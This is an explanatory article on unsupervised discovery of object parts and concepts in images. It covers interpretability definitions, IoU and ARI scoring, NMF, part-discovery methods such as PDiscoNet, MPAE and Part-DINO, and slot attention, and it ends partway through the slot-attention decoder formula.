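# Unsupervised discovery of parts and concepts in images, and how interpretable the results are

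## What are parts, objects and concepts in an image, and when is a learned feature interpretable?

Unsupervised discovery of parts and concepts is a branch of computer vision whose methods learn, from images alone, to divide an image into pieces and to describe many images with one shared set of components. Nobody outlines a wing or supplies the word "striped" during training. Researchers pursue this partly because labels are expensive. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, list the need for hand-labelled examples among the main drawbacks of methods that start from concepts people have chosen. Researchers also want networks that are easier to explain. People think about a photograph in terms of wings and stripes, not pixels, so a network whose internal units corresponded to wings and stripes would be easier to explain. Researchers test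 whether the learned units do correspond to such things in several ways, which may disagree.

### Parts, objects and concepts

In a photograph of two birds with striped bellies on a branch, the left bird's wing is a part, meaning a connected region of one image that belongs to a larger object. Each bird is an object, a whole thing in the scene made of one or more parts, and so is the branch. A concept recurs across images, and a system represents it with one shared unit or a small group of units. "Striped" is a concept if the same unit responds to both bellies and to a zebra in another photograph. "Wing" can also be a concept, in which case the photograph contains two wing parts, one on each bird, that belong to the same wing concept.

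In an image of two striped birds, one method might separate the birds cleanly without identifying their beaks as the same kind of thing, while another might detect every stripe without showing which bird it belongs to. Concepts can also overlap on the same pixel, unlike neighbouring parts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, a collection of labelled images in which one black pixel on a cat's leg carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A dark pixel on the left bird's belly could likewise be labelled "bird", "belly", "black" and "striped".

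Authors use the word "concept" in different ways. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, describe concepts as mental representations that people need to categorise things, and name five, which they also call parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Yeh and his co-authors use the word for a vector that represents a network's internal activity on inputs relevant to the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes what concepts do rather than defining them. He says a concept applies to some things and not to others, and whoever has learned it can perform certain tasks with it.

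The line between part and object is not always clear. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) notes that philosophy, linguistics and psychology have no agreed definition of an object, and adopts a working definition of an object as something self-contained that can be reused in other settings. Its example is a group of balloons in front of a forest. A viewer who sees half a balloon can guess the other half, because the inside of a balloon is predictable from the rest of it. If something hides a balloon completely, the trees around it give no hint that it was there, and the viewer fills the gap with forest.

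This helps with deciding where to cut, but it allows several answers. A house has walls and the walls have windows. A stack of chairs is one object to someone moving it and several to someone counting the chairs. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in asking image models to group pixels. If the marked point lies on a cat's ear, the model could outline the ear or the cat. The models were instructed to read the marked thing as a possessive, as in "the cat's ear", and to outline the owner. For their artificial birds, Hesse and his co-authors required each unit to be as small as possible while still having an ordinary one-word name and being attached directly to the body.

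A system that finds two beaks, two wings and two bellies in a photograph and a system that finds two birds may both be right. Comparing their results with outlines drawn by a person will favour whichever level, parts or whole objects, that person happened to outline.

### What a vision network does with the photograph

A vision network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. Most of the recent networks discussed here are vision transformers, which first cut the grid into small squares called patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches (14 rows of 14) if each is 16 pixels wide, and 256 if each is 14 pixels wide. For each patch the network computes a vector, called the patch feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares six vision transformers, whose patch features have 384 numbers in the smallest network and 768 in the others. A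 vision transformer's layers exchange information between patches, so the vector for the patch over the left bird's beak depends on both the beak and much of the surrounding picture. A unit is one of the numbers in a patch feature, or a quantity computed from them in a later step, and it "fires" on a patch when its value there is high.

The meaning of the numbers depends on how the network was trained. In supervised training, the network learns to predict class names that people have attached to the images. ImageNet, the standard collection, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A self-supervised encoder trains without these names and gets the right answers from the images themselves. Bau and his co-authors examined early tasks of this kind, such as colouring a picture, solving a puzzle and predicting the order of video frames. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are recent self-supervised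 encoders. CLIP and SigLIP, which are also widely used, learn from images together with text, so language has shaped their features.

Many discovery methods use the input itself as the training target, so they need no labels. An encoder compresses the image into a small set of vectors, a decoder reconstructs the image from those vectors alone, and training reduces the difference, usually the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between the input x and its reconstruction x̂. The target can be the pixels or, as in much recent work, the patch features of a pretrained encoder. Slot attention, in which a few vectors compete to represent regions of the image, learns this way. So do sparse autoencoders, which express each patch feature as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The hope is that limited capacity forces a sensible division of the image, since storing "bird" twice with two positions takes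 less space than storing every feather.

### Two scores for comparing regions

To check a discovered region, researchers compare it with a ground-truth mask, an outline that a person drew or that a simulator supplied. Intersection over union (IoU) compares one region with one mask. It is the number of pixels that lie in both, divided by the number that lie in at least one:

IoU(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

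Suppose the mask of the left bird's beak covers 40 pixels, a method's region covers 60, and 30 pixels lie in both. The union is 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 pixels, so the IoU is 30/70, about 0.43. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. If the method instead returns the whole bird, say 2,000 pixels including the whole beak, the IoU for the beak falls to 40/2,000, or 0.02. Missing and surplus pixels both lower the score. Papers usually report an average. In *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery*, for instance, Foo, Hsu and Lee (2025) match discovered objects with annotated ones and take the mean IoU over the matches.

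The adjusted Rand index (ARI) scores a whole division of the image and doesn't require matching regions to masks first. It is based on pairs of pixels. The method's division and the ground truth agree on a pair if both put the two pixels in the same group or both put them in different groups. The plain Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs on which they agree.

Shrink the photograph to six patches, three on each bird, which makes 15 pairs. A method wrongly assigns one of the left bird's patches to the right bird, so its groups have two and four members. Both divisions put 4 pairs together and both keep 6 pairs apart. The Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67, which sounds respectable, but a random division would also agree on many pairs. The standard correction keeps the group sizes fixed, shuffles the members and works out the average Rand index that results. With P pairs in all, Q₁ of them together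 in the ground truth and Q₂ together in the method's division, the formula in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) is

Expected RI = (2Q₁Q₂ − P(Q₁ + Q₂) + P²) / P²

Here P = 15, Q₁ = 6 and Q₂ = 7, so chance alone gives 0.51. The adjusted index rescales the raw one so that chance sits at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

ARI = (RI − Expected RI) / (1 − Expected RI)

For the six patches this comes to about 0.32.

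The correction matters more when there are more groups. If two people each divide 100 pixels at random into 20 groups of five, they will agree on about 92% of the pairs, because the two pixels in almost every pair are in different groups both times. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) contains a case in which the raw index is 0.677 and the adjusted one is −0.014, no better than chance.

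Two more groupings of the six patches show how ARI depends on the choice of level. A method that lumps both birds into one group scores 0. A method that separates the birds but also splits each into a beak patch and a pair of body patches scores 0.375. Every cut follows a real boundary, but the ground truth labels whole birds, so splitting off the beaks counts as a mistake. IoU and ARI measure only how well the regions match the ground truth, and the vector for a well-placed region may still hold information from elsewhere in the image.

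### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Even a feature with a perfect outline may or may not be interpretable, because researchers use that word for at least four different properties.

One definition of interpretability, used by Bau and his co-authors, is a match with concepts that people have labelled. They ran trained networks over Broden, which has labels for colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects. For each unit they found the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations, and took the locations above it as the unit's region. They then computed the IoU between these regions and every labelled concept, adding up the pixels over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and his co-authors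 report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the relative ordering of networks. The result also depends on the list of labels. The method cannot recognise that a unit follows a concept people understand if Broden lacks that concept. It can also give a unit a name that a person would not choose, as when it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines".

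A feature can also be called interpretable when people can predict where it fires. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, a participant sees nine images on which a feature fires strongly, heatmaps that show where it fires, and a synthetic image made to activate it as strongly as possible. The participant then clicks on the place in a new image where they expect the feature to fire. The test checks only whether this prediction is right, without using a list of concepts.

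A person may also be able to name the feature. In a companion task, participants saw the same kind of material and wrote a short description. Colin and colleagues scored how well each description fit the images and how closely different people's descriptions resembled one another. They needed both scores because people will find a name for almost anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of this tendency, citing topic modelling, a statistical way of sorting documents by vocabulary, where researchers' labels gave meaning to arbitrary clusters. Agreement between people protects against this only partly, because people tend to see patterns in the same ways.

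In the remaining sense, a feature is interpretable if it changes when its concept changes and not otherwise. A feature that stands for stripes should stop responding when somebody removes only the stripes from a bird's belly, and should not change when the bird moves to a different branch. Such edits are hard to make in ordinary photographs. *FunnyBirds* allows them because a renderer draws its 50 artificial species and can leave out the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. Hesse and colleagues built it to grade explanations of classifiers, but its pairs of images with and without a beak can also show whether a discovered feature responds to the beak.

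Observing images without editing them can mislead. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier that depends only on colour, in a collection where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The concept "cat" will appear related to the classifier's output although it has no effect on it. Similarly, if every striped bird in a collection sits on a branch, observation alone cannot distinguish a stripe feature from a branch feature. Freiesleben adds a requirement about the network itself: a unit represents a concept only if it fires on instances of the concept and if removing or altering the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

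In the bird photograph, a feature can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a feature fires on the striped bellies, and the list of labels has no entry for barred plumage. The feature matches no labelled concept, but people who have seen a few examples would click in the right place, and most of them would write "stripes". Or suppose a feature fires where the underside of a bird meets the branch. People would quickly learn where to click, but their descriptions would vary between "belly", "feet", "perch" and "shadow".

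A feature whose heatmap closely matches both beaks looks better than either of these. It has a high IoU with the beak masks, and participants click on the correct location and all label it "beak". But it may still fire after someone edits the beaks out, because it responds to the front edge of a head against a pale sky. Conversely, a feature may weaken steadily as someone fades the stripes, as a stripe feature should, but be spread so thinly over the whole bird that nobody could say where it fires.

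### What the training objective rewards

The reconstruction error measures none of the four properties. It sums squared differences over all pixels, and a beak of 40 pixels makes up less than 0.1% of a 224 by 224 photograph, so blurring the beak away barely increases the error. The leaves behind the birds may fill half the frame, so a model that uses its few vectors for leaves can have a very low error.

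Many different sets of units also reach exactly the same reconstruction error. Bau and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent for a classifier. They applied a random rotation Q to a layer of 256 units in a network that recognises places, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network gives the same answers as before, but the number of distinct labelled concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The same algebra applies to reconstruction. If a decoder D rebuilds the image from a vector z, then a decoder that computes D(Qᵀr) rebuilds it equally well from the rotated vector r = Qz. The error is therefore the same whether one unit stands for stripes or every unit blends stripes, sky and beak.

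The rotation experiment is also somewhat encouraging. The network learned the more readable version of its units even though the rotated version would have performed just as well, so something other than performance must have favoured it. But nothing in the objective guarantees that this will happen again. Foo and colleagues blame reconstruction and other indirect objectives for the failure of existing methods to assemble parts into whole objects. Some caution about this diagnosis is warranted because they were proposing a rival method, but the rotated units would perform just as well whether or not it is right.

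Designers of discovery methods therefore add their own restrictions. They limit the number of vectors, make regions compete for pixels, represent every image with the same finite codebook, or limit how many units can be active at once. If a unit comes to mean "striped", that must be because of restrictions like these, the network's architecture, or the images.

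## How can the parts of an image be found without labels?

One simple approach is to ban negative numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds every image in a collection by adding up a few basis images, with no negative pixels or weights. In *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, Lee and Seung (1999) applied it to 2,429 small photographs of faces. The basis images looked like pieces of faces, including several versions of a mouth and a nose.

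### Adding without subtracting

Write each image as a column of pixel brightnesses, and put the columns side by side to form a matrix V. NMF looks for two smaller matrices W and H such that

V ≈ WH, with no negative entry in W or H

Each column of W is a basis image, and each column of H contains the weights for rebuilding one image from them. Lee and Seung used 49 basis images for face photographs of 19 by 19 pixels, so W and H together needed about 137,000 numbers to approximate about 877,000 pixel values.

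The usual objective is the squared error ‖V − WH‖². To reduce it, Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, start from positive values and repeat two updates:

H_aμ ← H_aμ × (WᵀV)_aμ / (WᵀWH)_aμ

W_ia ← W_ia × (VHᵀ)_ia / (WHHᵀ)_ia

H_aμ is the weight of basis image a in image μ. The top of the fraction measures how much basis image a overlaps the real image, and the bottom measures how much it overlaps the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a, the fraction exceeds 1 and the weight grows. If the reconstruction is perfect, the fraction is 1 and the weight stays the same. Multiplying a non-negative entry by a non-negative factor never makes it negative. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises between steps, but the updates may reach a solution that is only locally best, so a different starting point can give a different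 answer.

The ban on subtraction favours parts because no term in the sum can take away brightness that another adds. If the sum has to reproduce an image exactly and one pixel is 0, every basis image that contributes must also be 0 at that pixel. A basis image of a whole face therefore fits only the faces that are bright everywhere it is, whereas a small piece fits many faces.

Given the four-pixel images (1,1,0,0), (0,0,1,1) and (1,1,1,1), NMF with two basis images finds the halves (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), which add up to the third image. Apart from reordering and rescaling, no other pair reproduces all three images exactly. NMF can only add basis images, so any basis image used for the first image must be dark in the last two pixels, and any used for the second must be dark in the first two. A basis image that met both conditions would be entirely dark, so one must be a multiple of the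 first image and the other a multiple of the second.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the best basis of a given size when negative numbers are allowed. For the same three images it returns ½(1,1,1,1) and ½(1,1,−1,−1), which are the scaled sum and difference of the two halves. Adding them gives the first image, because ½ and −½ cancel in the last two pixels. SVD and the two halves both reconstruct the images exactly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either. On the faces, principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD, also gave patterns that cover the whole face and cancel one another.

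### When several answers are exact

The two halves exactly rebuild the images (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2), with weights 2 and 1 for the first image and 1 and 2 for the second. The images themselves also work as basis images, each with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the other. So do infinitely many other pairs, such as (3,3,1,1) and (1,1,3,3), with weights 5/8 and 1/8 for the first image and 1/8 and 5/8 for the second. The earlier argument relied on pixels with the value 0, but these images have none, and most photographs of birds in daylight have few.

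*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden) explains geometrically when NMF has a unique answer. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and the non-negative mixtures of the basis images form a cone. NMF must find a cone that contains every data point and has no negative coordinates. If every pixel of every image is brighter than some positive amount, the points lie away from the boundary of the region where all coordinates are non-negative, so many cones fit around them. The answer can be unique only if some images lie on that boundary, which means some of their pixels are exactly 0.

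They prove that the answer is unique for collections that obey three rules:

- Every image is a non-negative sum of P parts, each of which appears in one of A positions.
- Each part in each position has at least one pixel that nothing else lights up.
- The collection contains all Aᴾ combinations of positions.

Any exact factorisation with A × P basis images then recovers the true parts, up to order and scale. Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, and NMF recovered all 16 limb images. The figure also had a torso that never moved, which violates the conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the limb images. This can happen because every drawing shows the left arm in one of its four positions, so adding the torso to all four left-arm images still rebuilds every drawing exactly. Similarly, if every bird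 in a collection sat on the same branch in the same place, NMF could include the branch in the bird parts.

Even where the rules hold, each part is tied to a place in the image, so the stick figure's left arm counts as four parts, one for each position. NMF compares a pixel only with the same pixel in other images, so it cannot match a beak at the top left of one photograph with a beak in the middle of another. Lee and Seung did not claim that their method would work for objects seen from very different viewpoints or objects with many joints.

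### Grouping patch features across images

Patch features remove much of this dependence on position. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. Patches in different images can also have similar features, so a patch on one bird's wing resembles wing patches on other birds.

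In 2021, Amir and colleagues found parts by clustering patch features from a frozen DINO network. They computed the features for many images, kept those from foreground patches and pooled them. They then ran k-means, which chooses K centres, assigns each feature to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned features, and repeats the last two steps. All images share the same centres, so cluster 3 might correspond to the beak in every photograph.

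Researchers score such clusters by comparing them with annotated parts in three collections. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species with 15 marked points per bird, CelebA has faces with five marked points, and PartImageNet has outlined parts of animals and vehicles. They report ARI and normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much the discovered part reveals about the annotated part. Both run up to 100 here and are calculated over the whole test set at once, so a cluster scores well only if it falls on the same part, such as the beak, across images. *PDiscoNet* (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) reduces the outlined parts in PartImageNet to their centre points before scoring, so a method may not lose any points for outlining a part badly.

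With 16 clusters on CUB, the method of Amir and colleagues reaches an NMI of 50.6 and an ARI of 26.1. On CelebA both scores are close to 0. According to van der Klis and colleagues, clustering works when most images contain the same parts and otherwise produces clusters with mixed meanings. But this doesn't explain their own CelebA result, since almost every face shows eyes, a nose and a mouth. The scores are more likely low because the five marked points sit close together and one large "face" cluster covers all of them.

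### Constraints on learned part maps

PDiscoNet learns parts during training instead of clustering afterwards. It trains on labels for bird species but not for parts. Its constraints have shaped much of the later work, including methods that use no labels.

The network learns one prototype vector p_k for each of K parts and one for the background. At each location u, it compares the feature z_u with every prototype:

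a_k(u) = exp(−‖z_u − p_k‖²) / Σ_l exp(−‖z_u − p_l‖²)

The values a_k(u) over the whole image form the map of part k. The network averages the features under each map into a part vector, predicts the species from each part vector separately and averages the predictions. During training it drops whole parts at random, so that it cannot rely on one part alone, such as the head.

Predicting the species does not by itself make the maps look like parts, so training adds four penalties:

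- Compactness: the vertical and horizontal variance of each map, averaged over the parts. Scattered maps cost more.
- Distinctness: the cosine similarity between the vectors of different parts.
- Presence: 1 − (1/K) Σ_k max a_k, where the maximum runs over all locations in a batch of images, after slight smoothing. Each part must appear somewhere in the batch.
- Consistency under transformation: the network shifts, rotates or scales the image, computes the maps, undoes the transformation and compares the result with the original maps.

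On CUB with 16 parts, PDiscoNet raised the NMI to 56.9 and the ARI to 38.1, and it classified birds slightly better than an ordinary network trained in the same setting (87.5% against 85.4%). These gains carried over only partly to PartImageNet. With 50 parts, its ARI was 14.2, below the 16.5 of label-free clustering, and its classification accuracy was 86.1%, against 90.8% for the ordinary network.

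The compactness penalty is a plausible cause. If a wing covers patches 4 and 5 in a row of 16, the variance of the map is 0.25. Adding a second bird whose wing covers patches 12 and 13 raises the variance to 16.25, although the map is just as correct. The penalty therefore pushes the network to ignore one of the birds.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, replace compactness with total variation, which adds up the changes between neighbouring locations:

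L_tv = (1/HW) Σ_k Σ_u |∇a_k(u)|

where H and W here are the height and width of the map. In the row of patches, one wing costs 2 (one step up and one step down) and two wings cost 4, however far apart they are. The penalty therefore discourages speckled maps without forcing parts to be small, round or single. To make up for the looser rule, Aniraj and colleagues also penalise maps that hesitate between parts and require some background near the edges of every image.

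With 16 parts on CUB, PDiscoFormer raised the NMI to 73.4 and the ARI to 55.8. PDiscoNet's ARI was 38.1 with its original network and 43.4 with the DINOv2 transformer that PDiscoFormer uses, so about 12 of the 18 points gained came from the new constraints and other changes rather than the better encoder. The effect of these changes is clearer on photographs of flowers, which often contain several blooms and irregular leaves. With two parts, the discovered foreground had a mean IoU with the true foreground of 73.6 for PDiscoFormer and 4.9 for PDiscoNet with the same kind of transformer.

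### Restoring masked images

PDiscoFormer still learns from class labels. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, replace the labels with a puzzle in which the network fills in the missing pieces of an image. Their method is called the Masked Part Autoencoder (MPAE), and it works as follows:

1. Hide 90% of the patches at random and compute features for the visible ones.
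2. From the whole image, compute one vector, called a part descriptor, for each of K parts and one for the background.
3. Compare the descriptors with a feature map from a frozen DINOv2 network, which gives a part map for each descriptor.
4. Fill each hidden patch with a mixture of descriptors, weighted by the part maps.
5. Restore the image from the filled-in patches and the visible ones, and train on the difference from the original.

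If a patch of the left bird's striped belly is hidden, the decoder receives the belly descriptor at that position, along with the few visible belly patches. It can restore the stripes only if the belly map covers the patches that look like belly and stops where the wing begins. Earlier methods rebuilt the whole image from the descriptors. Xia and colleagues argue that descriptors capture meaning better than fine appearance, so the visible patches must supply the appearance.

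They also loosen the presence rule, because no part appears in every image of a collection that contains both cars and birds. Each part must appear at least once in a small group of images, and each image must contain at least one part. A model could satisfy both requirements by covering each object with a single part, so a further penalty pulls each descriptor towards the average feature of its own region and away from the averages of other regions. They keep the total variation term and the penalty on ambiguous maps.

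MPAE beats PDiscoFormer on CUB with 16 parts, even though PDiscoFormer uses species names (see the table below). With eight parts, MPAE's NMI is slightly lower, 68.2 against 69.9. On faces it trails PDiscoNet. Xia and colleagues object that scoring on five points near the eyes, nose and mouth gives a method no credit for covering the whole face. The objection is fair, although every method is scored on the same points.

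MPAE uses DINOv2, while the published clustering scores come from the older DINO, so comparing them needs care. When Xia and colleagues ran MPAE with DINO and 50 parts on PartImageNet, its NMI was 39.1, barely above the 37.8 of clustering, but its ARI was 70.1 against 16.5. MPAE's restoration error includes a comparison made by VGG-19, an older image classifier. Without that comparison, its NMI on a larger version of PartImageNet falls from 55.1 to 19.7. The standard VGG-19 was trained on ImageNet's class labels, so if Xia and colleagues used that version, MPAE depends indirectly on labels.

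### Taking the boundaries from the image

A patch on the edge between wing and belly contains pixels from both. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects DINOv2 features on 26,459 foreground patches from PartImageNet, of which 21.9% contained more than one part. They used two measures of how clearly a patch's feature matched one part rather than another. The match tended to be less clear for patches closer to a boundary, with moderate correlations of 0.36 and −0.38 on the two measures. Mixed pixels may not be the only cause, since a transformer also passes information between neighbouring patches.

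Part-DINO finds boundaries in the image itself and uses DINOv2 only to group the resulting regions. It first isolates the object with SAM 3, a segmentation model. An edge detector then measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, in four directions. The watershed algorithm treats these measurements as heights in a landscape, floods it from the low points and draws a boundary wherever two pools meet. Part-DINO merges tiny regions into their most similar neighbours, averages the DINOv2 features inside each region and clusters the regions with K-means. It involves no training and adds about 72 milliseconds to the roughly 600 that SAM 3 and DINOv2 take.

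Rawlekar and colleagues replaced patches with regions one step at a time on CUB with four parts. Clustering patches gave an NMI of 32.8. Building the cluster centres from regions raised it to 39.3, and then assigning whole regions to those centres raised it to 53.9. With 16 parts, regions based on edges in the image gave an ARI of 46.0, compared with 39.0 for regions based on edges in the DINOv2 features.

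The table gives NMI and ARI, in that order, for the largest number of parts the papers report, which is 16 for birds and faces and 50 for the smaller version of PartImageNet.

| Method | Class labels in training | Birds (CUB) | Faces (CelebA) | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of DINO features, as published | no | 50.6 / 26.1 | 3.3 / 0.1 | 37.8 / 16.5 |
| The same, re-run by Rawlekar and colleagues | no | 56.9 / 35.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 40.4 / 60.0 |
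| PDiscoNet | yes | 56.9 / 38.1 | 77.4 / 70.5 | 41.5 / 14.2 |
| PDiscoFormer | yes | 73.4 / 55.8 | not reported | 46.3 / 62.2 |
| MPAE | no | 79.0 / 66.6 | 70.2 / 60.3 | 53.7 / 74.2 |
| Part-DINO | no training | 65.5 / 46.0 | 41.0 / 25.2 | 30.1 / 65.4 |

When the clustering baseline was re-run with DINOv2 and SAM 3 masks, its ARI on PartImageNet rose from 16.5 to 60.0. Much of the progress on PartImageNet may therefore come from better encoders and cleaner separation of object and background, more than from better ways of finding parts. On the same dataset, Part-DINO scores about 5 points higher than the stronger baseline on ARI but about 10 points lower on NMI, a loss that Rawlekar and colleagues call marginal. Its advantage is clearer on birds and faces. It beats MPAE on both scores only on the larger version of PartImageNet with eight parts, and by a few points at most.

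Methods that need no training can still depend on human input. Segment Anything, the family that includes SAM 3, learns from masks. For collections with several kinds of object, Part-DINO also needs reference images already sorted by category. It builds a separate set of parts for each category, so a cat's head and a dog's head cannot share a part, whereas in MPAE they can.

Rawlekar and colleagues name two limits: the user must choose the number of parts, and the edges depend on contrast. In the bird photograph, the dark bars on the belly would produce strong edges inside a single part, and the clustering would have to rejoin the pieces. A brown wing against a brown flank might produce no edge, so a region could spill from one part into the other.

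### What the constraints assume

Every constraint assumes something about what parts are like, and experiments by Xia and colleagues show how much the results depend on that assumption. They put earlier constraints into MPAE one at a time, with 50 parts on the larger version of PartImageNet. Requiring every part to appear in every image made training collapse, with an NMI of 1.9 against 55.1 for the full method. Replacing total variation and its companion penalty with the old compactness penalty gave an NMI of 17.3.

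The looser presence rule still relies on an assumption about how common parts are. With groups of eight faces, MPAE divides faces into sensible regions. With groups of 32, a part has to appear in only one face per group, and the model assigns parts to sunglasses and hands. Its NMI falls from 59.6 to 25.5. On PartImageNet, which has many kinds of object, the best group size is 64 and small groups do worse. Xia and colleagues therefore use eight for collections with one kind of object and 64 for mixed ones, so the user has to know which kind of collection they have.

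In the paper's own results, lowering the weight of the shape penalties from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts the ARI from 72.9 to 31.4, although it describes the method as insensitive to its penalty weights. Someone without annotated parts could not compute the ARI to detect this drop.

The background rule, which PDiscoFormer and MPAE share, requires background near the border of every image. This works when the bird is in the middle of the frame, but in a close-up where the bird's head fills the picture, the rule pushes the network to label some feathers as background.

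MPAE uses a penalty to stop one part from covering a whole object. Without it, the average number of parts per image falls from 9.3 to 3.9, and in some images the model only separates the object from its background. With eight parts, however, removing the penalty raises the NMI from 33.5 to 55.7 and the ARI from 65.1 to 76.5. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores accompany a failure to find parts. The scores probably rise because of how PartImageNet names its parts. It has 11 broad kinds of object and 41 part names, with two to five parts for each kind, so a unit that recognises only "some kind of car" has already ruled out most of the names. A high NMI or ARI on PartImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a method has divided objects into parts.

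*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of parts vary between images. Its model learns a bank of 1,024 prototypes and uses at most 16 of them for each image, instead of one short list of parts that all images share. It assigns every location to exactly one of the chosen prototypes and learns by predicting a frozen DINOv2 network's summary of the whole image, with penalties on the maps similar to PDiscoFormer's. A car and a bird can then use different parts, and the user does not have to specify how many each has. The model nearly matches DINOv2 on ImageNet classification (83.2% against 83.4%), so the chosen prototypes and their stored variations preserve what the classifier needs, but this does not show that the prototypes are parts. On the more relevant test of using a part in one image to retrieve the same part in others, the model beat the other self-supervised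 methods on most measures. Training also balances how often the model uses each prototype, which could make it harder to find rare parts such as a crest.

These maps don't show which bird a part belongs to. Even a perfect "wing" map of the photograph would mark the wings of both birds without linking either bird's wings to its beak.

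## How does slot attention divide a scene into objects?

To link a wing to the correct beak, a model needs a separate record of each bird. Slot attention keeps these records in a small set of vectors called slots, which compete to explain the regions of an image. Ideally, the photograph of two birds would produce one slot for the left bird with all its parts, one for the right bird, one for the branch and one for the background. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and much of the later work on finding whole objects without labels builds on it.

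Two models from 2019, MONet and IODINE, already described a scene with a set of vectors, each meant for one object. IODINE decodes rough vectors into an image, compares that image with the original pixel by pixel, and uses the differences to improve the vectors. It repeats this cycle several times for every image, and MONet also alternates repeatedly between encoding and decoding, which takes a lot of computation. Slot attention repeats only a short calculation between the encoder and the decoder, and it decodes only once. On CLEVR6, a collection of rendered scenes with three to six simple objects, IODINE needed about seven days of training on eight graphics processors, while slot attention needed about one.

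### One round of competition

The encoder turns the image into N patch features x₁, …, x_N, which also carry information about position. Slot attention then groups them into K slots:

1. Draw K starting slots at random from one normal distribution, whose mean and spread the model has learned.
2. Use learned linear maps to turn each patch feature x_i into a key k(x_i) and a value v(x_i), and each slot s_j into a query q(s_j). The score M_ij = k(x_i)·q(s_j) / √D measures how well patch i matches slot j, where D is the length of the key and query vectors.
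3. For each patch, convert its scores into shares across the slots: a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il). The shares of one patch add up to 1.
4. For each slot, divide its shares by their total over all patches: w_ij = a_ij / Σ_l a_lj. The weights of one slot now add up to 1.
5. Average the values with these weights: u_j = Σ_i w_ij v(x_i).
6. Update the slot from its old state and u_j with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of the old state to keep. A second small network can refine the result.

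During training the model repeats steps 2 to 6 three times.

The competition comes from step 3. Ordinary attention, as in a transformer, skips that step and converts each slot's scores directly into weights over the patches, so one slot's weights do not depend on what the other slots match. The difference shows up with only three patches and two slots, A and B:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
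| Score for A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score for B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B's weights with ordinary attention | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A's share of each patch (step 3) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| B's share of each patch (step 3) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| A's weights (step 4) | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| B's weights (step 4) | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Patch 1 is slot B's best match, so it dominates B's update under ordinary attention. But it matches slot A even better, so when the slots compete, B receives only 27% of it. Patch 3 matches both slots equally, so they split it evenly. That half is B's largest share of any patch, so B moves towards patch 3 rather than patch 1, which goes mostly to A.

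Suppose patches 1 and 2 lie on the left bird and patch 3 on the branch. With ordinary attention, A would take 94% of its update from the bird and B would take 79%, so both slots would end up describing the bird. With competition, A takes 76% from the bird and B takes 56% from the branch. B's next query will then resemble the branch more, which should raise its score for patch 3. In the rendered scenes that Locatello and colleagues examined, a slot's region still covered parts of several objects after the first round, but by the second the slots had largely settled on single objects.

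Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to a soft version of k-means, the clustering method that Amir and colleagues used to find parts. The slots act as cluster centres, but the model learns how to compare patches with centres and how to move the centres. The slots start afresh for each image, unlike the shared centres of Amir and colleagues, so slot 3 may hold a bird in one image and a leaf in the next. Any slot can therefore take any object, and a user can change the number of slots after training. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well with eleven slots. The drawback is that the slots do not identify two birds in different photographs as instances of one concept. Some models address this by dividing each slot into blocks for attributes such as colour.

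### Why rendered scenes were easy and photographs were not

The original model learns by rebuilding the image. Its decoder copies a slot to every position of a grid and adds information about the position. A small network, the same one for every slot, turns the grid into a full-size colour image c_j and a mask. At each pixel u the masks go through a softmax across slots, which gives weights α_j(u) that add up to 1, and the reconstruction is

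x̂(u) = Σ_j α_j(u) c_j(u)

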